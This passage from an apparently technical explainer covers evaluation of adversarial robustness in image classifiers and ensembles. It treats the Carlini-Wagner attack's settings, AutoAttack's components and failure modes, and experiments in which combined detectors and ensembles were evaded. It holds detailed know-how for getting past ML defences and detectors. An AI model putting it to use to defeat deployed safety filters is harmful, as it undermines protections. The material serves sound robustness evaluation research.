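$$x'_j=\tfrac12(\tanh w_j+1)$$

and optimizes $w_j$, which can take any value. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can work poorly with optimizers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image behind the optimizer's back. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, an optimizer of this kind. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took much longer.

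### Searching for c

Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by $a$, and the model's margin is $1+10a$. The model fails just past $a=-0.1$, so the smallest distance is 0.1. With $\kappa=0$ the attack minimizes

$$a^2+c\max(1+10a,\,0).$$

While the model still classifies the input correctly, the derivative is $2a+10c$, which is zero at $a=-5c$. With $c=0.01$, the attack settles at $a=-0.05$, where the margin is still 0.5 and more iterations would not reduce it. The attack reaches the boundary only when $c$ is at least 0.02.

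The attacker doesn't know this threshold and has to search for it. In the code that Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, wrote for the $\ell_2$ attack, $c$ starts at 0.001 and grows tenfold after each failure. After the first success, the search bisects between the largest $c$ that failed and the smallest that worked. In the example, the nine default steps go like this:

| Step | $c$ | Result | Threshold lies between |
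|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | failure | 0.001 and unknown |
| 2 | 0.01 | failure | 0.01 and unknown |
| 3 | 0.1 | success | 0.01 and 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.055 | success | 0.01 and 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.0325 | success | 0.01 and 0.0325 |
| 6 | 0.0213 | success | 0.01 and 0.0213 |
| 7 | 0.0156 | failure | 0.0156 and 0.0213 |
| 8 | 0.0184 | failure | 0.0184 and 0.0213 |
| 9 | 0.0198 | failure | 0.0198 and 0.0213 |

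Each step restarts from the original image, and the attack returns the closest misclassified image from all nine steps, so the last three failures don't affect the result. If the first $c$ had worked, the search would have bisected between zero and 0.001.

In this linear example, every $c$ above the threshold gives the same distance, so the search could have stopped at step 3. In a real network, a large $c$ makes the first iterations move too quickly towards misclassification, and they end up farther from the original input than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. The smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

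### Settings, and what they do to the distance

The original paper used 20 search steps with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. Twenty-step PGD needs 20. Later users have cut the cost a great deal. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a testing library, has much smaller defaults, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) keeps most of the settings in Carlini's code but runs only 50 iterations per step:

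| | Search steps | Iterations per step | Learning rate | Starting $c$ | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's code | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* | 9 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 450 |

Any change that fools the model is at least as large as the smallest one that does, so a badly run Carlini-Wagner attack either overestimates that minimum or finds no adversarial example. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is.

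Some reduction in iterations is harmless. Carlini and Wagner report that Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Fifty iterations can be too few, partly because of the $\tanh$. Adam normally moves each variable by no more than about the learning rate per iteration, so 50 iterations at 0.01 move $w_j$ by about 0.5. This can change a mid-grey pixel by 0.23, but it can darken a pixel at 0.99 by less than 0.02. In Carlini's code, a pure black pixel starts at $w_j\approx-7.6$ and needs roughly 760 iterations at this rate to reach mid-grey. A 50-iteration run on MNIST would therefore leave the black background almost unchanged. A higher learning rate partly compensates, but Carlini warns in the code comments that it gives less accurate results.

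Too few search steps leave $c$ badly tuned. Starting from 0.001, five steps reach $c=10$ at most. If the fifth step is the first to succeed, no steps remain for bisection, and the measured distance comes from a value of $c$ that may be nearly ten times too large. The starting value hardly matters when the search has many steps.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions fixing $c$ to save time, and *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents another library, describes $c$ only as a hyperparameter. In the one-pixel example, a fixed $c$ of 0.01 would make the model appear robust at any distance. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a third version, which searches for $c$ but replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search, and stops when $c$ passes an upper limit. A paper that reports "C&W with default settings" therefore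 needs to name the library. Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. For a relative of PGD under an $\ell_1$ bound on CIFAR-10, *AttackBench* (2024) measured an optimality score of 90.9% with the original code and 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version.

### From distances to robust accuracy

The attack produces one distance $d_k$ per image. Set $d_k=0$ if the model misclassifies the unaltered image and $d_k=\infty$ if the attack finds nothing. Robust accuracy at a bound $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images whose distance exceeds the bound:

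$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb 1[d_k>\varepsilon].$$

Five images with distances 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and $\infty$ give a robust accuracy of 60% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 40% at 1.0 and 20% at 1.5. One Carlini-Wagner run covers every bound, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. The same conversion works for FAB, another minimum-distance attack and one of the four in AutoAttack.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, used a threshold of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for Fashion-MNIST. Their ensembles assign each class a codeword, a string of bits. Each member is a binary network that predicts one bit, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword best fits the members' outputs. Philippon and Gagné attacked the whole ensemble with five search steps of 1,000 iterations. Their best CIFAR-10 ensemble,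 with 16 independent members, kept 30.5% accuracy at the threshold. Because a squashing function at the members' outputs can mask gradients, they repeated the attack without it, which lowered accuracy to 27.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same two attacks left 18.7% and 15.8% accuracy.

When the attack targets one member, this formula gives only the member score. For the ensemble score, an image beyond the threshold doesn't count as a successful attack even if it fools every member.

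Many papers instead report the mean distance, which can mislead because it leaves out failed attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties, the probability margin succeeded in only 44% of cases, presumably the easier ones, and its mean distance of 3.22 covers only those. This makes it look better than the logit margin, whose mean was 3.47. A distance threshold avoids this problem because an image counts as robust when the attack on it fails.

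The measured distance also depends on the target class. Against one MNIST network, the full attack had a mean distance of 1.36 for the easiest wrong class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if no error lies within the bound, so the formula should use only the distance for the easiest wrong class.

### Two attacks called "CW"

Many papers use "CW" for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin as its loss. That attack has a fixed bound and a step size, usually under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but no distance term and no search for $c$. For example, the 46.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with a margin loss is a PGD result. Carlini and Wagner also designed a minimum-distance attack for $\ell_\infty$. It penalizes every pixel change above a limit $\tau$, and lowers $\tau$ by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

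Philippon and Gagné report both attacks in separate columns. For their best CIFAR-10 ensemble, accuracy was 41.8% under PGD with the margin loss and 30.5% under the full attack. These figures don't show that the full attack is stronger, because PGD used an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.031 and the full attack used an $\ell_2$ bound of 1.0. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.72, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ bound, but that bound allows much larger changes to a few pixels. The PGD figure was also too high. When Philippon and Gagné scored the last successful iterate instead of the final one, it fell to 26.6%, below the full attack's figure.

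If a table lists "CW" with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 and 20 or 30 steps, the attack is almost certainly PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. If that loss keeps its floor at $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ is zero, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the attack fools the model. An attack on a single member therefore stops there, even if most of the allowed perturbation is unused.

### How kappa affects transfer

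With $\kappa=0$, the full attack ends just past the attacked member's decision boundary, because beyond it the penalty is flat and the distance term pulls the image back toward the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may make the model classify the image correctly again. Even rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can have this effect, so Carlini and Wagner followed the rounding with a search that repairs the example where necessary. There is little reason to expect another member, whose boundary lies elsewhere, to misclassify the same image.

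With a positive $\kappa$, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. In the earlier PGD example, the ensemble averages the margins $1+10a$ and $1+4a$. An attack on the first member with $\kappa=0$ stops at $a=-0.1$, before it fools the ensemble. With $\kappa=0.5$, it continues to $a=-0.15$ and fools the ensemble at a distance 50% larger.

An averaging ensemble can also fail when only one member does. Let the other member's margin be $1+10b$, which depends on a different pixel. Attacking the first member never changes $b$, but with $\kappa$ above 1 it makes the first margin negative enough to outweigh the second. This requires changing the first member's pixel by more than 0.2. A joint attack can succeed by changing both pixels by just over 0.1, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.14. At a threshold of 0.17, the ensemble would therefore look robust under the single-member attack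 at every value of $\kappa$, even though the joint attack would succeed.

Carlini and Wagner measured transfer with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They computed examples on one and tested them on the other:

| Target network | Transfer as $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 40 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | rises linearly up to $\kappa=20$, then stays near 100% |
| Defensively distilled | reaches 100% only at $\kappa=40$ |

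The attacks that produced these rates had no distance limit, and higher confidence requires larger changes. Near-perfect transfer at $\kappa=20$ therefore doesn't imply near-zero robust accuracy at any particular distance threshold.

The effect of $\kappa=20$ also varies between networks, because $\kappa$ is measured in the attacked member's logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes none of its predictions, but $\kappa=20$ is then only as strict as $\kappa=2$ was before. Logit scales differed by even more in Carlini and Wagner's paper, where the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. An evaluator can set $\kappa$ relative to the member's margins on unaltered images, try several values, and count an image as broken if any example within the threshold fools the ensemble.

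### One objective for a combined defence

The objective extends easily to several networks, since the penalty can include all of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Example Defenses* for three defences that combine weaker ones. They drew 100 test images per dataset and attacked those the model classified correctly.

Feature squeezing runs one network on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. To attack this defence, He et al. ran the network on the original and the smoothed copy in parallel and gave both gradients equal weight. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they left that copy out of the gradient calculation. They included it in the final check and kept only examples that the detector accepted.

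In the second defence, a general classifier works with specialists that each know only some of the classes. The specialists come in pairs that split the ten MNIST digits between them, so ten of the twenty know any given digit. The attack added up the penalties of every member that knew the target digit:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j\,:\,t\in U_j}J\big(z_j(x'),t\big),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that member $j$ knows and $J$ is the penalty. One image thus had to fool eleven networks in the same way. If $J$ is the margin penalty with $\kappa=0$, a member's term goes flat once that member is wrong, and the attack concentrates on the others. The averaged cross-entropy of the previous section does the opposite and gives most weight to members that are already wrong.

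The third defence rejects an image if any of three independently published detectors flags it. He et al. added an extra class, "adversarial", and computed its logit from the highest of the three detector scores. This class has the highest logit whenever a detector flags the image, provided the classifier's top logit is positive. An ordinary attack towards any other wrong class then has to get past all three detectors.

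| Defence | Dataset | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ distance, combined defence | Mean distance, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 100% | 4.76 | 1.38 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.601 | 0.214 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 100% | 2.50 | 1.38 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | no rate given | 0.18 | 0.11 |

He et al. conclude that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. The distances support this better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The mean of 4.76 for feature squeezing on MNIST is more than three times the threshold that Philippon and Gagné used for Fashion-MNIST, whose images are the same size. At that threshold, feature squeezing might have kept much of its accuracy, despite the attack's 100% success rate. The increase in distance for the specialists is probably overstated, though, because the attack on them used random target digits,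 which alone increase the distance, while the baseline of 1.38 seems to come from an untargeted attack on a different network.

In the feature squeezing tests on CIFAR-10, attacking colour reduction alone required a mean distance of 0.945, more than the 0.601 for the full defence that contains it. This is odd because an image that gets past the full defence must produce similar outputs from all three copies, so it should usually fool the colour-reduced copy as well. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed closer examples. If He and colleagues had missed closer examples when attacking the combination instead, the error would have made combining look helpful.

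They also computed examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two:

| Detector attacked | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong: a separate classifier trained to spot adversarial images | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen: a similar classifier that reads the network's inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman: a density estimate on the last hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

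Each of the other two detectors still caught about four in five of the examples made to evade only the Feinman detector. The attack on all three together evaded every detector at a mean distance only 0.07 greater than an attack on an undefended network required.

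## How AutoAttack is configured

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They designed it to need no tuning because badly chosen step sizes and losses had made many defences look stronger than they were. The user supplies a model, labelled images, a norm and a perturbation bound, and everything else has a preset value.

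AutoAttack treats the model as one function from images to class scores, even if several networks produce those scores. It therefore does not reweight an ensemble's members during the attack, as some other attacks do. It is a joint attack when run on the ensemble's combined output and a single-member attack when run on one network.

The standard version consists of these parts, in this order:

| Part | What it tries to do | Runs per image | Length of a run |
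|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raise the loss within the norm bound | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | lift a chosen wrong class above the true one within the bound | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | find the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | find an error within the bound without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

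The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

### The step-size rule

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. If $u_{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from $x_k$, APGD moves to

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+0.75\,(u_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big).$$

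APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to move any pixel across its whole allowed range. With steps this large, plain PGD would jump between corners of the allowed set, but APGD's momentum prevents this. For example, if a pixel starts at its original value, moves to $+\varepsilon$ on the first step, and its gradient then changes sign, PGD would move it to $-\varepsilon$, while APGD moves it to $-0.25\varepsilon$.

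In a run of 100 iterations, APGD reviews the step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss. After each halving, APGD continues from the best point found so far. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to a sixteenth of one pixel level if APGD halves it every time. The checkpoints are fractions of the total budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations uses the largest step size for at least the first 220.

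Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The six versions combined three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ was most often the best of the six. Average robust accuracy was:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step $\varepsilon/4$ | APGD |
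|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The step-size rule lowered average robust accuracy by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four or five. PGD clearly beat APGD on only a few models, mostly ones where a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences mask their gradients, and that PGD with huge steps does better because it acts as a kind of random search.

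### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

One CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 evaluation had logits so large that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while targeted APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

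The difference of logits ratio (DLR) makes such rescaling unnecessary:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the true class's margin. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the ratio stays the same. Logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class true, give $-2/4=-0.5$, and so do logits of 50, 30 and 10. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either. A plain margin loss ignores an added constant but not a change of scale.

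DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive only when the model is wrong. The loss rises when the second-highest logit approaches the highest and, because of the denominator, when the third-highest falls further below the highest. The attack therefore tends to concentrate on one competing class.

For a chosen target class $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

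With the original denominator, this loss would always equal −1 when the true class ranked first and the target ranked third. Including the fourth-largest logit fixes this, but the standard version then needs a model with at least four classes. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs reduced accuracy more than five untargeted runs for 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.48 points.

### FAB and Square

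At each iteration, the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the decision boundary with a flat surface, then moves towards the nearest point on it while staying close to the original image. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and the target class.

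FAB's adversarial examples, like Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa=0$, end at the decision boundary, so a slight change in the classifier can make them fail. Croce and Hein saw this with JEM-0 and JEM-10, two related classifiers with random components. When they computed examples on JEM-0 and tested them on JEM-10, accuracy was 63.07% on FAB's examples and 11.69% on those from APGD with cross-entropy. Two members of an ensemble usually differ more than two versions of one classifier, so FAB is probably the least useful of AutoAttack's four attacks for testing transfer.

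Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Because the attack uses only the model's scores, it can succeed where gradients are misleading. One defence in the evaluation made the network's output change discontinuously with the image. Against it, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 32.34% and Square lowered it to 20.44%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so even the standard result had considerably overstated this model's robustness.

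### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the standard version of AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-iteration PGD variant.

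Each part did badly somewhere. The next table gives the largest gap between each part and the best part on the same model, as Croce and Hein report it, with the scores behind it:

| Part | Largest shortfall | Its score on that model | Best part's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD with DLR | under 12 points | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square) |
| Targeted FAB | 59 points | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square) |
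| Square | 70 points | 71.43% | 0.53% (targeted APGD) |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 89 points | 89.48% | 0.00% (targeted APGD and FAB) |

The figure for Square seems to leave out a model in the paper's appendix, an ensemble of three small networks trained to be diverse. The ensemble's accuracy was 88.55% under Square alone and 0.01% under targeted APGD. A gradient-free attack with this budget is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient-based attack when an ensemble has usable gradients.

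Combining the attacks also helps when none of them fails badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% when an image counted only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks.

### The version for randomised models

If a model's output changes from run to run, a gradient computed on one run may not help on the next. For such models, APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same point before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein used the untargeted losses for these models and usually left out FAB. They ran Square for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000, and it accepted a change only if the change helped on average over 20 evaluations. To score the result, they classified each attacked image five times and chose the example that the model got wrong most often.

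In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always lower than reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. Attacks using cross-entropy reduced accuracy more than attacks using DLR in every test. Croce and Hein point out that raising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the true class, which matters because a randomised model may correctly classify a barely misclassified input on the next run.

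The standard version of AutoAttack can stop too early on a randomised model. Buntender modified the code in *AutoAttackFix* because AutoAttack decides from a single evaluation whether an example has succeeded. If an ensemble draws one of three members at random and an example fools only one of them, a single check has a one-in-three chance of recording a success and ending the search for a better example. The ensemble would still classify the recorded example correctly two times in three.

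When the evaluator has every member's weights, computing one gradient per member may be better than averaging 20 random gradients. With ten equally likely members, 20 draws miss any given member about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$). Computing each member's gradient once covers all ten with half as many gradient computations.

### What the tool needs from an ensemble

AutoAttack requires a single vector of class scores that behave like logits. An ensemble that averages logits already produces one. For other combination rules, the evaluator has to decide what to pass to the tool.

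Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and the evaluator passes these averages to AutoAttack as if they were logits. The cross-entropy loss then applies a second softmax. With ten classes, this turns a true-class probability of 1 into 0.23, and a true-class probability of 0 into 0.085 when the ensemble is certain of a wrong class. This limits the loss to a narrow range, but in exact arithmetic it would do little harm to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the gradient still points almost exactly towards a lower average probability for the true class.

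The trouble comes from the members' own softmax functions. When the members are confident, they shrink the gradient before AutoAttack's loss comes into play, and rounding distorts what remains and can eventually erase it. The DLR loss can't repair this, since it only cancels the scale of the numbers it receives. Suppose that all members give the same logits for three classes, with the first class true:

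| DLR computed from | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Averaged probabilities | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Logarithms of averaged probabilities | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The loss is almost flat at its minimum of −1.00. Square has a similar problem, because it can't detect a small improvement if the score rounds to the same number before and after the change.

The table's last row is the remedy. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the classes, so the ensemble's predictions stay the same, and a softmax applied to $\log P$ gives back exactly $P$. Cross-entropy then becomes the ensemble's true cross-entropy. The software should compute the logarithm from the members' log-probabilities,

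$$\log P(x)_c=\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big(\log p_i(x)_c\big)-\log n,$$

with a numerically stable routine for the right-hand side. If it first averages rounded probabilities and then takes the logarithm, the lost digits don't come back.

Hard voting is worse because a vote count stays constant until some member changes its answer, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This leaves APGD without a direction to move in and FAB without a way to estimate the boundary. Only Square can still work, because it doesn't use gradients. If the ensemble outputs the share of votes for each class, Square can use a change from 3–0 to 2–1 to guide its search. If the ensemble outputs only the winning class, Square gets no feedback until the ensemble is wrong. High robust accuracy under AutoAttack may therefore come entirely from a voting ensemble's output format.

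To get useful gradients, the evaluator can attack the members' average logits or log-probabilities and score the results on the vote. But AutoAttack measures success on the output it receives, and the average and the vote can give different predictions. In the earlier case of margins 2, 2 and −10, AutoAttack would record a success on the average logits and stop attacking the image, although the vote is still right. With margins of 10, −1 and −1, the vote is already wrong, but AutoAttack would record no success. The evaluator should therefore save the images that each of AutoAttack's component attacks produces and check the vote on all of them.

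Since September 2021, the AutoAttack code has automatically warned users when the standard version may be unsuitable for a model. These checks are useful, but someone who knows how an ensemble combines its members can avoid the problems they flag before running the attack.

### What happens when it runs on one member

*Less Is More?*, a 2025 study of AutoAttack's components by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, confirms that each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Skipping the other images doesn't change the measured robustness when the attacked model is also the one being scored.

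AutoAttack skips images on which an earlier attack has already succeeded. When it attacks a single member but the evaluator scores the ensemble, this can leave out many adversarial examples that might have fooled the ensemble. Suppose APGD with cross-entropy fools the member on 950 of 1,000 images. Targeted APGD, FAB and Square then run on at most the other 50. The ensemble is therefore tested on only one adversarial example for each of the 950, although the four attacks could have produced up to 20. If the ensemble classifies that one example correctly, the image counts as robust, even if one of the missing examples would have fooled it.

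When the attacked member is easily fooled, AutoAttack runs little beyond its first part. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the forward and backward passes that AutoAttack used under an $\ell_\infty$ bound. On three CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy fell to zero, it used between 183 and 195 passes per image, about as many as 100 iterations of APGD use. On a robust model it used 6,691. The members of an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks would usually be easily fooled, and a result labelled "AutoAttack on one member" would then be little more than a 100-step PGD result.

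Evaluation code that saves only successful attacks may return images unaltered if the attack fails to fool the member or the member already misclassifies them. The ensemble score then includes clean images, although a perturbed version that didn't fool the member might still have fooled the ensemble.

Running AutoAttack's four attacks separately on every image avoids these problems. The evaluator scores the ensemble on each result and takes the worst case for each image. The attacks don't depend on one another, and Croce and Hein's tables give a separate score for each. Separate runs take more compute because every image goes through all four attacks.

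### How close AutoAttack comes to stronger attacks

Melis and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of their models were adversarially trained, and the fourth relied on obscured gradients. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, without random starts or gradient averaging, the attack success rate rose as follows:

| Attacks run so far | Robust model 1 | Robust model 2 | Robust model 3 | Model with obscured gradients |
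|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the robust models, FAB and Square together added at most 0.1 points, and on the first of these models they raised the running time from 556 to 2,449 seconds. But Square added almost 11 points on the fourth model, so an evaluator who isn't sure that an ensemble's gradients are sound should keep it.

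A single attack can now come close to the whole series. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which raises

$$p_{\max}-p_y,$$

the gap between the most probable wrong class and the true class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients. One lowers the true class's probability, with weight $p_y$, and the other raises that of the strongest wrong class, with weight $p_{\max}$. The attack begins with a stage that uses only one of the two probabilities and then switches to their difference.

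Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 highly ranked models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It left accuracy at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and on CIFAR-10 it needed about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. When followed by targeted APGD, it left accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all 29 models, in about a quarter of the time. The leaderboard's models are adversarially trained and probably less confident than ordinary networks, so the softmax destroys less of their gradient. This may explain why PMA succeeds using probabilities, despite the advice against passing them to AutoAttack.

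Running PMA together with 16 other attacks showed how much AutoAttack had missed on ten CIFAR-10 models. The gap was between 0.07 and 0.18 points for nine of them and 0.99 points for the tenth. Xie and colleagues list the tenth model as "Mixing", which suggests that it blends the outputs of several classifiers, so it may be the most like an ensemble. However, one model is not enough to show that AutoAttack is less accurate on ensembles.

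Scionis and colleagues took a different approach in July 2026. They assembled sets of minimum-norm attacks, the family to which FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack belong. Starting from an empty set, their method repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack promised the largest improvement per query, judged on 17 training models. They then compared the finished sets with AutoAttack on 13 other models at the usual bounds. With 12,000 queries per image, the average differences were:

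| Norm | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Models on which the new set did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

The largest $\ell_2$ gap was on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set of attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most published evaluations use, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger on average.

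These small gaps come from models that were attacked and scored as a whole, most of which get their robustness from adversarial training. AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of less conventional defences, and adaptive attacks have since shown some of its high scores to be wrong. The 2026 sets might not catch such cases either, because they contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues warn that the sets do not faithfully evaluate defences with obscured gradients or non-differentiable parts, a description that fits an ensemble deciding by hard vote.

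## Ten small networks attacked through one member and through all

In an early experiment, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) trained ensembles of ten small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and proposed them as a defence without adversarial training in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. A joint attack on all the members lowered the ensemble's accuracy more than an attack on a single member when the attacks took one step, but less when they took eight. The eight-step result is unexpected because a joint attack has more information and should therefore lower accuracy more.

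The ten members differed in one of four ways, depending on the ensemble. The first ensemble used one architecture with different random starting weights, and the second also varied the architecture slightly, for example by adding a convolutional layer to one member. The third used bagging, which trains each member on its own sample drawn with replacement from the training set. Each sample contains on average 63.2% of the distinct images. The fourth added small Gaussian noise to the training images so that each member trained on slightly different data. All four ensembles averaged their members' probabilities.

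Strauss and colleagues attacked each ensemble with two gradients:

$$g_{\text{one}}=\nabla_x L_i(x,y),\qquad g_{\text{all}}=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\nabla_x L_j(x,y),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of member $i$. The second is the gradient of the average loss, which is not the gradient of the ensemble's own output. They used each gradient in FGSM and in BIM, the version of PGD without a random start, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

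| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM bound | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| BIM bound | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| BIM step size | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| BIM steps | 8 | 8 |

With random starting weights as the only difference between members, accuracy was:

| Dataset and attack | Attacked member, scored alone | Ensemble, one member attacked | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
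| CIFAR-10, BIM | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, BIM | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |

Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 84.5% and the MNIST ensemble 99.4%.

Under FGSM, attacking through the members' average gradient is more effective against the ensemble than attacking through a single member, as expected. Under BIM, the single-member attack is stronger, by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on MNIST. The same reversal appears for all four kinds of ensemble on both datasets, although the gap shrinks to about 5 or 6 points when the members were trained on noisy images.

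Both BIM attacks searched the same allowed set, so the average-gradient attack missed adversarial examples that were in it. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble correctly classified at least 16% of the test images under this attack but misclassified them under the single-member attack. Strauss and colleagues called the result surprising, but they used only the average gradient when they compared ensembles with other defences. In that comparison, their bagged ensemble had 72% accuracy under BIM on CIFAR-10, against 31% for an adversarially trained network and 36% for a distilled one. In their own results, the single-member attack lowers the ensemble's accuracy to 56%. That is still higher than the other two networks, but they were attacked directly, while the 56% comes from a transferred attack.

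### Do the gradients block one another?

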